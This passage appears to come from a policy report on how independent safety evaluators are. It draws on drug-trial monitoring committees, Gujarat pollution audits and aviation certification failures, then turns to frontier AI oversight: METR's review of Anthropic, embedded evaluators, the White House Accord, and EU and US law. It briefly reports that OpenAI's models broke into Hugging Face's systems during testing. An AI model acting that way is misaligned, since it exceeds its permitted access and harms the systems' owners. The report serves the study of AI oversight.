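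The FDA's draft is stricter about financial ties than its 2006 guidance. *How to use a data monitoring committee in clinical trials* (2024), by lawyers at Hogan Lovells, compares the wording. In 2006 the FDA recommended that members "generally have no ongoing financial relationship" with a commercial sponsor, apart from their pay for serving on the committee. The draft drops "generally" and extends the recommendation to the sponsor's "direct competitors", meaning companies studying a product that competes or would compete with the one in the trial.

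Hogan Lovells warns that this could have broad effects in fields where few companies work on a disease. It could also be awkward to apply, because a fee for serving on a rival's committee looks like an ongoing financial relationship. Yet in its notice about the draft, the FDA asks only that charters provide for identifying such service, which suggests that it does not mean to forbid it in every case.

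### Why the sponsor is allowed to pay

The FDA describes independence as a matter of degree and says that committees are rarely, if ever, entirely independent of the sponsor, which generally chooses the members, gives them their task and pays them. EMA would prefer complete independence but regards some of these ties as unavoidable. The sponsor funds the trial, so it is usually the one to pay members for their time. The FDA also worries that too narrow a definition of independence would exclude the most knowledgeable researchers, who have usually had some contact with others in their field.

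The sponsor pays committee members a fee for their time, but they should have no financial stake in the result. Because the sponsor cannot see interim results, it does not know which findings it would want members to play down. It also cannot read the records of their closed sessions until the trial is over, when the FDA can read them too and ask for the data behind each interim analysis. The sponsor has its own reasons to accept these limits, since it needs the FDA to trust the trial and is less likely to get into trouble over trading in its shares if it has not seen interim results.

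These safeguards are weaker against pressure that does not depend on the results. Members who hope for another appointment already know that the company usually wants its drug to succeed. Some critics want a public body to choose the members instead. But a single body would struggle to find the right experts for every industry trial, so a milder proposal is for the FDA or an ethics board to check the sponsor's choices.

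### The LIGHT trial

In 2015, a leak by the sponsor, Orexigen, wrecked a trial of its weight-loss drug Contrave. The drug had raised blood pressure and heart rate in earlier studies, so Orexigen had to show that it did not endanger the heart. The trial, called LIGHT, enrolled about 9,000 overweight and obese patients with other risk factors for heart disease. It was to continue until 378 of them had a heart attack, a stroke or a fatal cardiovascular event.

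The FDA agreed to consider approving the drug after about a quarter of these events if the results ruled out a doubling of the risk. The trial would then continue, still blinded, to see whether it could also rule out a 40% increase. Under a data access plan, the committee would share the early results only with the FDA and a small team at Orexigen.

Those results looked excellent, with 35 events on Contrave and 59 on placebo. The FDA approved the drug in September 2014, but told Orexigen to run a new trial because it had learned that more than 100 people, including the company's board, had seen the results.

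On 3 March 2015, Orexigen published the early figures in a securities filing about a patent, which claimed that the drug improved cardiovascular outcomes. Orexigen's shares rose 32%, according to BioCentury's *Release of Contrave data validates FDA's demand for second trial* (2015). That same day, the committee was reviewing newer results, in which most of the benefit had disappeared.

| Part of the trial | Events on Contrave | Events on placebo | Hazard ratio |
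|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 35 | 59 | 0.59 |
| Second quarter | 55 | 43 | 1.29 |
| First half | 90 | 102 | 0.88 |
| Whole trial, as far as it went | 119 | 124 | 0.95 |

The hazard ratio compares how often events occurred in the two groups, and a ratio below 1 favours the drug. The first-quarter figure suggested Contrave cut the risk by 41%, but it was based on only 94 events. Steven Nissen, the cardiologist who led the trial, said in NEJM's *Diet Drug Study Crashes and Burns in the Wake of Leaked Results* (2015) that nobody could be certain whether the reversal was a return to the average or an early sign of long-term harm.

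The committee recommended continuing the trial and keeping the new results confidential. The trial's steering committee decided that the leak had made this impossible. Nissen explained in TCTMD's *Controversial LIGHT Trial Now Published but Fails to Illuminate CV Risks* (2016) that patients could leave the trial to take the drug, which was already on sale, and that doctors would hesitate to give half their patients a placebo if they had read that the drug protected the heart.

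After six weeks of negotiations, Orexigen and its partner Takeda announced the end of the trial without publishing the halfway results. Nissen's hospital, the Cleveland Clinic, published them in a press release, *Unauthorized Release of Data Compromised Integrity of Study* (2015). BioCentury's *Orexigen falls after LIGHT update and trial termination* (2015) reported that Orexigen's shares fell 14%. The trial had reached 64% of its planned events and could not answer the question about a 40% increase.

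Joshua Sharfstein, a former senior FDA official, and Bruce Psaty argued in an editorial that the researchers could have released the halfway results to correct the company's claim and continued the trial instead of stopping it. This would have dealt with the false impression but shown patients and doctors even more of the interim data.

Most of these accounts come from people who were in dispute with Orexigen. Fleming chaired LIGHT's monitoring committee and, with Nissen, had first proposed approving drugs on early results of this kind. But months before the public leak, the FDA had concluded that Orexigen broke the agreement, and nobody disputes the event counts.

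The monitoring committee did its job in the LIGHT trial. The breach happened because the rules let some people at the company see the interim results, with only the company's promise to keep them confidential. Two diabetes drugs had reached the market by the same route without a leak, so companies can keep that promise. Sharfstein suggested that the investigators send interim results directly to the FDA, so that confidentiality wouldn't depend on the company's promise.

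### Problems with recruitment, charters and contracts

The FDA and EMA both want at least some members, and especially the chair, to have served on a monitoring committee before, which makes it hard for newcomers to gain experience. Few members have had formal training. A committee of the Society for Clinical Trials (SCT) proposed a training programme, mentoring for new members and a registry of potential members. A larger pool would make sponsors less dependent on the same few experts and make stricter rules on conflicts of interest easier to follow, but sponsors would still choose the members.

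A sponsor that drafts the charter can shape the committee's work before it begins. Fleming and colleagues object to charters that set rigid procedures instead of principles, and the FDA has noticed that charters are getting longer. The committee has the right to refuse a charter, which gives it some protection. The FDA also expects sponsors to let members use their own judgement when the results cross a statistical threshold for stopping the trial, since a drug that clearly works may be causing unexpected harm.

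Fleming and colleagues are more worried about contracts. Companies often offer members a standard outsourcing contract that treats them as suppliers helping to develop the product. Its confidentiality terms usually last long after the trial, so a member who believes the sponsor is misleading the public about the results could be sued for speaking out. Fleming and colleagues recommend agreements that describe members as independent scientists and indemnify them against legal claims arising from their service.

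For serious disputes, the paper suggests a mediator, perhaps chosen by a professional society, who would hear both sides and give an opinion on what the public should be told. Sponsors might agree in order to protect their reputation for good science and ethics. Concern for reputation did not stop Orexigen, so a mediator would probably help most with companies that already care what researchers and regulators think of them.

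### The reverse arrangement in AI

A drug trial's monitoring committee sees all the results, including some that the sponsor does not see. Access is reversed in frontier AI, where the developer sees everything and the evaluator sees only part, usually little more than a checkpoint accessed through an API.

Copying the medical arrangement directly would not work for AI. Trial results come from hospitals, so they can go to the committee's statistician without passing through the sponsor's managers. An AI model runs on the developer's computers, and the developer has to study its behaviour to build it and find its faults. The greater problem in AI is that evaluators know much less about the model than the developer does, and can reach a wrong verdict as a result.

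A drug company that pays a data monitoring committee (DMC) does not know what the committee is seeing, but an AI developer may already know which tests would make it look bad and can steer its evaluator away from them. This weakens the case for letting a developer pay its evaluator. A paid AI evaluator therefore needs a right to the kind of evidence that a DMC gets automatically.

Other parts of the arrangement would transfer more easily to AI evaluation. A charter agreed before testing could specify which versions of the model the evaluator will see and what it can ask for later. Evaluators could discuss their findings without the developer's staff in the room and keep records that a regulator could read. They could also keep their test questions secret so the developer cannot train a model to pass them.

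The closest medical parallel to AI safety evaluation is the early drug trial. At that stage the company still holds most of the knowledge about the drug, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) accepts a monitoring group that includes both company staff and outsiders, under a name other than "data monitoring committee".

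## Does independence make evaluators' findings more accurate?

The rules for functional safety and clinical trials are based on the assumption that an independent assessor judges better, but they do not measure how much better. Measuring this requires a way to establish the truth without relying on the assessor. That is possible for factory pollution, because a second team can sample the same chimney a few days later and compare the readings.

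Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested the effect of making auditors more independent in a field experiment in Gujarat, India. Auditors reported far more truthfully when the plants they inspected no longer chose or paid them. But the reform also included closer supervision of the auditors, so the improvement can't be attributed to independence alone.

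### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court began requiring plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the air and waste water, and report to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

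A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about $800, but plants reported paying about $480 on average. At that price, many auditors could not have taken all the required measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers worked with the regulator and used a lottery to move 233 plants to a new system for 2009 and 2010, while 240 stayed on the old one. The new system had four parts:

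- The researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, and the plant had to use that one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, whatever the report contained.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random fifth of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the fee varied from $700 to $1,050, depending on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks.

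Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked plants on the old system, so the researchers could measure how honest the auditors were under each. The paper's estimates imply these shares of readings within the legal limits:

| System | According to auditors | According to re-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old one, auditors had favoured figures that looked plausible. They reported that 73% of plants emitted soot and dust at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the re-checks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit. Under the new system, auditors put fewer plants in that range, but their figure of 39% was still above the 14% found in the re-checks.

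Some firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more violations at the plants it was assigned than at the plants that had hired it. The improvement therefore did not come from the new system attracting more honest auditors. In Gujarat, at least, changing the incentives removed most of the bias, although some psychologists have argued that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

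About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mainly because of cleaner waste water. The effect depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

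The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations. In the year before the study, about one plant in ten had lost its water or electricity at least once as a penalty. More honest reports would probably have had less effect if the regulator had been unable or unwilling to act on them.

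### What the experiment cannot separate

Random assignment and central payment made the auditors more independent. The re-checks and accuracy pay gave them a reason to be careful, but an employer could use both with its own staff. The fee was also almost twice what plants had been paying, so auditors could afford to do an honest audit. Because the researchers introduced these changes together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

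Duflo and colleagues thought each part depended on the others. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor paid from a central fund would have reason to build a reputation for leniency. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking samples. Without re-checks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor at little risk.

Two weaker findings suggest that supervision helped on its own. The pollution readings auditors reported rose sharply when they began to be paid for accuracy, although this finding rests on comparing one year with the next. The researchers also found tentative signs that auditors became more accurate at plants under the old system after a recent re-check, even though those plants still chose and paid them.

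The effect may not be the same size in other fields. Auditors in Gujarat were making up numbers, so there was a lot of room for improvement. An AI evaluator who wants to keep a developer's goodwill is more likely to soften a sentence or skip an awkward test than to invent results, and a reform might change that behaviour more or less than the Gujarat reform changed fabrication.

Some evidence comes from work that needs more judgement. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Griffin and Tang, which found that a credit rating agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the more business-minded team that rated them. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Because both teams worked for the same agency, this gives some support to the view in functional safety that a separate department can be a useful check.

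### The Nimrod safety case

An adviser can be separate from the people who wrote a safety case and still miss their mistakes. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017) explains in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

The Nimrod's safety case should have identified this danger. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* recounts that, between 2001 and 2005, the defence company BAE Systems wrote the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence project team wrote the third. Another company, QinetiQ, was the independent adviser. In November 2004, a duct burst on a different Nimrod, which should have alerted everyone involved.

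*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry led by senior lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that was full of errors and missed the key dangers. BAE Systems bore substantial responsibility, and QinetiQ bore a share because it had signed off BAE's work without reading the reports.

QinetiQ lacked informational independence. It was not part of BAE, but it relied on BAE's account of the hazards instead of examining the evidence. Unlike the imaginary Calder Institute, which could not get the evidence it needed, QinetiQ could have read the reports but did not, so a contractual right to information would not have helped. A requirement to record which documents it had read and which hazards it had checked might have exposed the problem before the aircraft was lost.

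QinetiQ was also in a weak organisational position because it was advising the ministry's project team, which was helping to write the safety case and wanted it finished. An adviser who reports only to the people responsible for the work may have nobody else to tell if those people don't want to hear bad news.

### Delegated certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft as safe, but Boeing's own employees had done some of the checking on the FAA's behalf. They did so under a programme, required by Congress, that lets manufacturers carry out part of the certification.

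The US House Transportation Committee blamed both Boeing and the FAA. *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) cites faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Democratic majority staff wrote the committee's report. According to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, the report describes intense pressure to keep production on schedule and the withholding of crucial safety information about MCAS, the flight-control software involved in both crashes.

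Organisational independence failed first. The employees who acted for the FAA worked for Boeing, whose aircraft they were judging, and Boeing was in a hurry. Banning them from owning Boeing shares would not have solved this, because their salaries and careers would still have depended on the company. The arrangement also weakened the FAA's informational independence, since the FAA relied on Boeing for information about the software.

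Being separate from Boeing was not enough to protect the FAA's judgement either. Plane & Pilot reports that the agency sometimes overruled its own technical experts. In those cases, people outside Boeing had the necessary knowledge and objected, but did not have the authority to decide the outcome.

The Nimrod and 737 MAX crashes show how a formally independent check can fail, but not how often. Official inquiries investigate crashes and rarely look at aircraft that flew safely because an outsider noticed a bad assumption, so studying only accidents makes independent checking look less effective than it is.

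### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In November 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claims about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR had seen a private version of Anthropic's report as well as the public one, so it could compare the two.

The Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own safety rules, includes a threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that one way to reach the threshold is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" two years' worth of normal progress in a single year. AI's contribution to the research must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling.

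In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) publicly stated that leading indicators showed acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

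Anthropic publicly described the factor as "less than two". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's statement was literally true, but a reader would not have guessed from it how close the company was to its own threshold.

Despite this dispute, METR agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low. METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, but Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

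On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in a filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this claim on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, although it was uncertain.

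The November statement does not prove that METR was right. METR's doubt was about the models of July, while Anthropic's decision depended on forecasts. Anthropic also had months of newer data, and it had warned on 2 November, before METR published, that it might meet the threshold imminently. METR's review may have influenced the decision, but the timing alone does not show that it did.

METR's independence seems to have mattered most for what the public learned. METR took the 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures, so people inside the company could have worked it out too. But METR had less reason to prefer the more reassuring wording, and it could publish a different one.

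METR had also reviewed the same section of Anthropic's previous report, from February. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. When Anthropic summarised a staff survey, it had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model, supported it. If METR had said only whether it agreed with the conclusion, its review would not have shown that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate.

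### Whether distance costs expertise

Aviation has the same tension between expertise and distance, and this tension provides the best defence of Boeing's role in certification. The Special Committee to Review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process (2020), a panel of outside experts, examined the 737 MAX programme for the US transport secretary. FreightWaves' *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX* reports that the panel wanted changes but warned against dismantling the delegation system, which it considered effective and a significant contributor to the world's safest aviation system.

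The panel had a point, because a manufacturer's engineers know a new aircraft better than most government inspectors could, and an agency that refused their help would need far more staff or would check less. But a good overall safety record does not show that delegation is equally safe for every decision. Delegation may work well for familiar parts but badly for new software that a company is under pressure to approve.

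Auditors in Gujarat lost very little accuracy by being independent of the plants they audited, because the work was routine. The randomly assigned auditors used the same standard methods as before and did not need to know how a plant's managers thought. Judging how much AI has accelerated a company's research is much harder, and an outsider who has seen only the released models may get it badly wrong.

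METR's experience suggests that better access to information may change an evaluator's findings even when its independence stays the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. After Anthropic let the team study internal data and interview staff, most of its members concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before. METR had the same funders and governance throughout, so the change probably came mainly from better information, although some of the acceleration happened after METR formed its earlier expectations.

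Evaluators need access to expertise and evidence, but they can get both without working for the developer. Researchers employed by Anthropic explained the company's figures to METR, and METR drew its own conclusions. This arrangement takes the company's time and cooperation, and an outsider may still fail to ask about something that an insider would know to mention.

Insiders make mistakes too. Zinner found that Anthropic had added to its share-offering documents an admission that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it had happened. Anthropic's staff had more expertise and access than any evaluator, but much of their evidence came from results that lagged behind the research. An independent evaluator using the same late evidence would not solve this problem.

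### What evidence about AI evaluators is missing

METR's review involved one evaluator and one company, and it lacks the features that made the Gujarat results convincing. No evaluator chosen and paid by Anthropic examined the same material, so there is no way to tell how much METR's independence changed the verdict. Nobody has an equivalent of Gujarat's second pollution sample to check the verdict against, either. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion to the review, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

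The estimate is also very uncertain. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave an acceleration of about 1.9, but other assumptions about the tests' difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Even people with similar independence can read such evidence differently. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's public assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the redacted material.

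An experiment could provide better evidence for some kinds of evaluation. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman, in which the person paying for an inspection secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. Researchers could similarly plant a dangerous behaviour in copies of an AI model and ask several evaluators to test them. A lottery would decide whether the developer chose and paid each evaluator or an outside body assigned and paid them from a central fund. If all the evaluators had the same access and time, a difference between the two groups in the share that reported the planted behaviour would show the effect of independence.

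The researchers could then vary access separately to test whether a paid consultant with internal records would find more than a laboratory in Calder's position but publish less. They would need each evaluator's private notes as well as the published report.

There are only a few frontier developers, compared with 473 plants in Gujarat, so the lottery would have to assign evaluators to many separate tests instead of whole companies to different systems. The evaluators might also behave unusually well if they knew they were in an experiment. The method would also work only for faults researchers know how to plant, which excludes many of the questions METR had to answer about Anthropic.

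## Who evaluates frontier models now, and what do laws and pledges require?

Developers run most of the safety tests they publish, and a small group of government bodies, nonprofits and companies runs the rest. No law in the European Union or the United States yet requires a frontier developer to hire an independent evaluator, though Illinois will from 2028. Until then, outside evaluation depends on a voluntary European code, the pledges of autumn 2026 and each developer's own policy.

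### How much of the testing is external

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, matched every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models to its evaluator. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% were internal. The remaining 166 or so average about two per system card, and the same few outside evaluators appear in the cards of different developers.

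The figure covers only published testing. Developers probably run many tests that never reach a system card, so the internal share of all testing is likely higher. But a count of system cards also misses outside work that isn't tied to a model's release, such as METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, and it gives a brief test through an API the same weight as a month of work with internal records.

A developer has to test its own models constantly, so a high share of internal testing is not in itself a fault. Whether an outsider has checked the most serious dangers matters more, and an overall percentage cannot show that.

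Developers have mostly kept the right to decide whether outsiders test their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded companies' published safety policies and scored OpenAI's 25% on having third parties repeat its evaluations. OpenAI had promised to work with outsiders only if it judged that a release needed deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". It could therefore skip outside testing if it decided a model didn't need it or if it found nobody suitable.

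### Government institutes, nonprofits and companies

Brundage and colleagues describe a field made up of a few government agencies and a few specialised private evaluators, which often focus on one kind of danger. Developers have since brought in others. Anthropic now works with the consulting firm Accenture, and in November 2026 OpenAI named Transluce and Goodfire, along with METR and Apollo Research, as embedded assessors.

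| Evaluator | Legal form | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Part of the UK government | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Part of the US Department of Commerce | Capabilities and security |
| METR | Nonprofit | AI agents and loss of control |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | How models behave, including with vulnerable users |
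| SecureBio | Nonprofit | Biological risks |
| Apollo Research | Company | Deception by models |
| Goodfire | Company | Interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings |
| Irregular | Company | Cybersecurity |
| Accenture | Company listed on the stock market | General consulting |

An evaluator's legal form only partly determines its independence. A developer can invest in an evaluator that is a company, but it cannot buy a stake in a nonprofit, because nonprofits have no shares. A nonprofit can still depend on a developer for access, and its staff may have friends, spouses or former colleagues at the developer.

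Government institutes do not need a developer's money, but they answer to politicians whose priorities change. The UK institute has had an evaluation team since November 2023. It was renamed from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and its American counterpart also dropped "safety" from its name that year.

Ten governments, counting the European Union as one, belong to a network of such bodies, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, advises third-party evaluators on choosing tests, getting a model to perform at its best and recording results. It covers only tests that software can mark, and leaves out red-teaming, tests of AI agents and the interpretation of results. These are the parts of the job where an evaluator has most room for judgement and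 a developer has most to gain from influencing that judgement.

On 18 September, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that more firms were competing to become the industry's accepted evaluators. Some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing groups were too close to the leading companies. Possible alternatives included businesses that already test AI for clients, such as the defence contractor Booz Allen. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. A rival would have the expertise and no loyalty to the developer, but it would profit from a negative verdict and could learn trade secrets during the review.

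### From the Hugging Face incident to the pledges

The race began after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal testing. METR investigated the incident. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development because of the incident and because AI had begun to speed up AI research. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, he proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately, without waiting for competitors.

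Amodei's argument was about informational independence. Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

The essay compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objected that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. The objection is sound because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, while a developer can end a voluntary pledge and face mainly embarrassment. The pledge is still worth having, since an embedded team may find things that nobody outside would have found.

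Within days, Musk and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had also called publicly for embedded evaluators. Their statements left open what an evaluator would need in order to be credible. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations proposed an answer on 18 September in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with five conditions:

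- **Independence.** Developers should not own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. Evaluators should keep full editorial control, and should disclose and reduce conflicts of interest.
- **Several points of view.** Each developer should embed more than one organisation, covering different risks, and let them explain where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
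- **Transparency.** Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and should be able to speak directly to the company's board. Developers may redact only for a limited time and only to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
- **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators who reach unflattering conclusions need protection from retaliatory lawsuits and confidence that their funding will continue.
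- **Access.** Evaluators should see what senior employees doing comparable risk assessments can see, except for sensitive data that belongs to customers or other outsiders.

The letter is more demanding than the functional safety standard IEC 61508, which has no rules on payment or publication, but it is less exact about personal ties. A lead evaluator with shares in the developer would have to disclose them and "mitigate" the conflict, which might or might not mean selling them. The five conditions also give evaluators no authority over the company, so it could meet all of them and still change nothing after a damning report.

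Some signatories work for METR, Transluce and SecureBio, and they have a stake in rules that would protect their funding and access. They also know from experience where developers apply pressure. Other signatories, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, do not run evaluation organisations.

The Forum wants developers and governments to turn such conditions into enforceable standards, and it offers its own terms, AEF-1, as an example. The early adopters it lists are all evaluators: METR for its *Frontier Risk Report*, Transluce for a mental health evaluation, and SecureBio in its working principles. An evaluator can adopt conflict-of-interest rules on its own, but it needs the developer's agreement to get better access or freedom to publish.

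Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access in October. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), independent evaluators should hold no equity in the developer and should not depend on it financially or operationally. This standard is stricter than the Forum's letter about shares. Anthropic also reported early talks with Hugging Face about becoming an evaluator. Hugging Face has good reason to take escaped AI agents seriously, though it is itself an AI company.

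### The White House Accord

On 29 September, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls, and an independent board committee should receive all the reports and see that the company fixes the problems.

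The structure resembles the one large companies use for auditing their accounts, and it gives the auditor someone to report to besides the managers who built the controls. QinetiQ, the adviser on the Nimrod safety case, had no such separate reporting line. But the accord creates no legal duty. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

The accord also had no dates at first. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies agreed to these deadlines in December, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI:

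| What each company agreed to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Engage an outside auditor | End of 2026 |
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of 2026 |
| Publish a timetable for technical safety controls | End of 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent board committee check its compliance | End of January 2027 |

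Companies must therefore hire an auditor a month before the standards it will check are due. An auditor hired early could improve those standards, but it would later be reviewing its own advice, a self-review threat that accountants guard against. The audit itself has no completion deadline. The reported terms also don't explain what would make an auditor independent, so a company could claim to have kept its promise whether it hired METR, an accountancy firm or a consultancy that earns millions from other work for the company.

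### What the law requires

The European Union regulates frontier models through its AI Act, which applies to companies that sell in Europe, wherever they are based. Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier AI.

| Law or code | Outside evaluation | Does it define independence? |
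|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Expected of signatories, with exceptions | Yes, in general terms |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission may appoint independent experts | Not in the Act; draft rules list criteria |
| California's SB 53 | No audit | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | No audit | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yearly audit from 2028 | Partly, through limits on financial ties |

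Signatories to the European code agree to have qualified independent external evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to doing their own testing. The code's glossary defines independence as freedom from financial, operational and managerial dependence on the developer, and from its control over the conclusions. Two exceptions weaken this commitment. A developer does not need an outside evaluator if its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process. It is also excused if it searches early for a qualified evaluator, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and cannot appoint one, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

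The second exception is hard to avoid while there are so few evaluators, and a rule that developers could not follow would be worse. The first is more troubling because the developer itself judges whether its new model is as safe as the last one. A company that has overlooked a new danger will sincerely conclude that it is, and no outsider will be there to correct the mistake.

**The Commission's own experts.** Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model itself, and Article 92 of the AI Act lets it appoint independent experts to do so. This takes the choice of evaluator away from the developer, which neither the code nor any of the American laws does. But the Commission evaluates models only when it sees a need, so most may never be evaluated this way.

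The Act leaves the meaning of "independent" to implementing rules. The Commission's draft of March 2026 lists criteria covering links in ownership, governance, management, staff and resources, and contracts during the previous 12 months. Writing on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, Uuk (2026) points out in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* that the Commission would only have to take these criteria "into account", so an expert could fail one and still serve. Uuk also notes that the draft omits research grants, seats on advisory boards and arrangements for access to computing power. It does not require experts to declare their interests either, although the Commission requires this of the scientific panel that advises it on AI.

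The lack of a duty to declare interests is the easiest gap to close and probably the most damaging to leave open, because officials cannot weigh a conflict of interest they don't know about. The argument for loose criteria is that strict ones would exclude many of the few people able to do the work. That argument doesn't apply to a duty to declare interests, which excludes nobody.

**California and New York.** California's law requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to report how much outside evaluators were involved before a release, though a developer could report that none were. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that neither state requires an independent audit. New York initially passed a requirement similar to Illinois's, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show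 Your Work* (2026), but its amended law does not contain one.

Illinois's governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in July 2026. From 1 January 2028, developers that train a frontier model and have yearly revenue above $500 million must hire a third party to audit them every year. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result, and neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. Auditors must have experience working with experts in frontier AI safety, and the developer must give them all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what it has published.

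The act does not define "financial interest". Shares clearly count, but a court might have to decide whether a large consulting contract does. Personal ties do not disqualify an auditor. The auditor only has to list the conflicts of interest of everyone involved in the audit. The developer still chooses its own auditor and does not have to change auditors after a few years.

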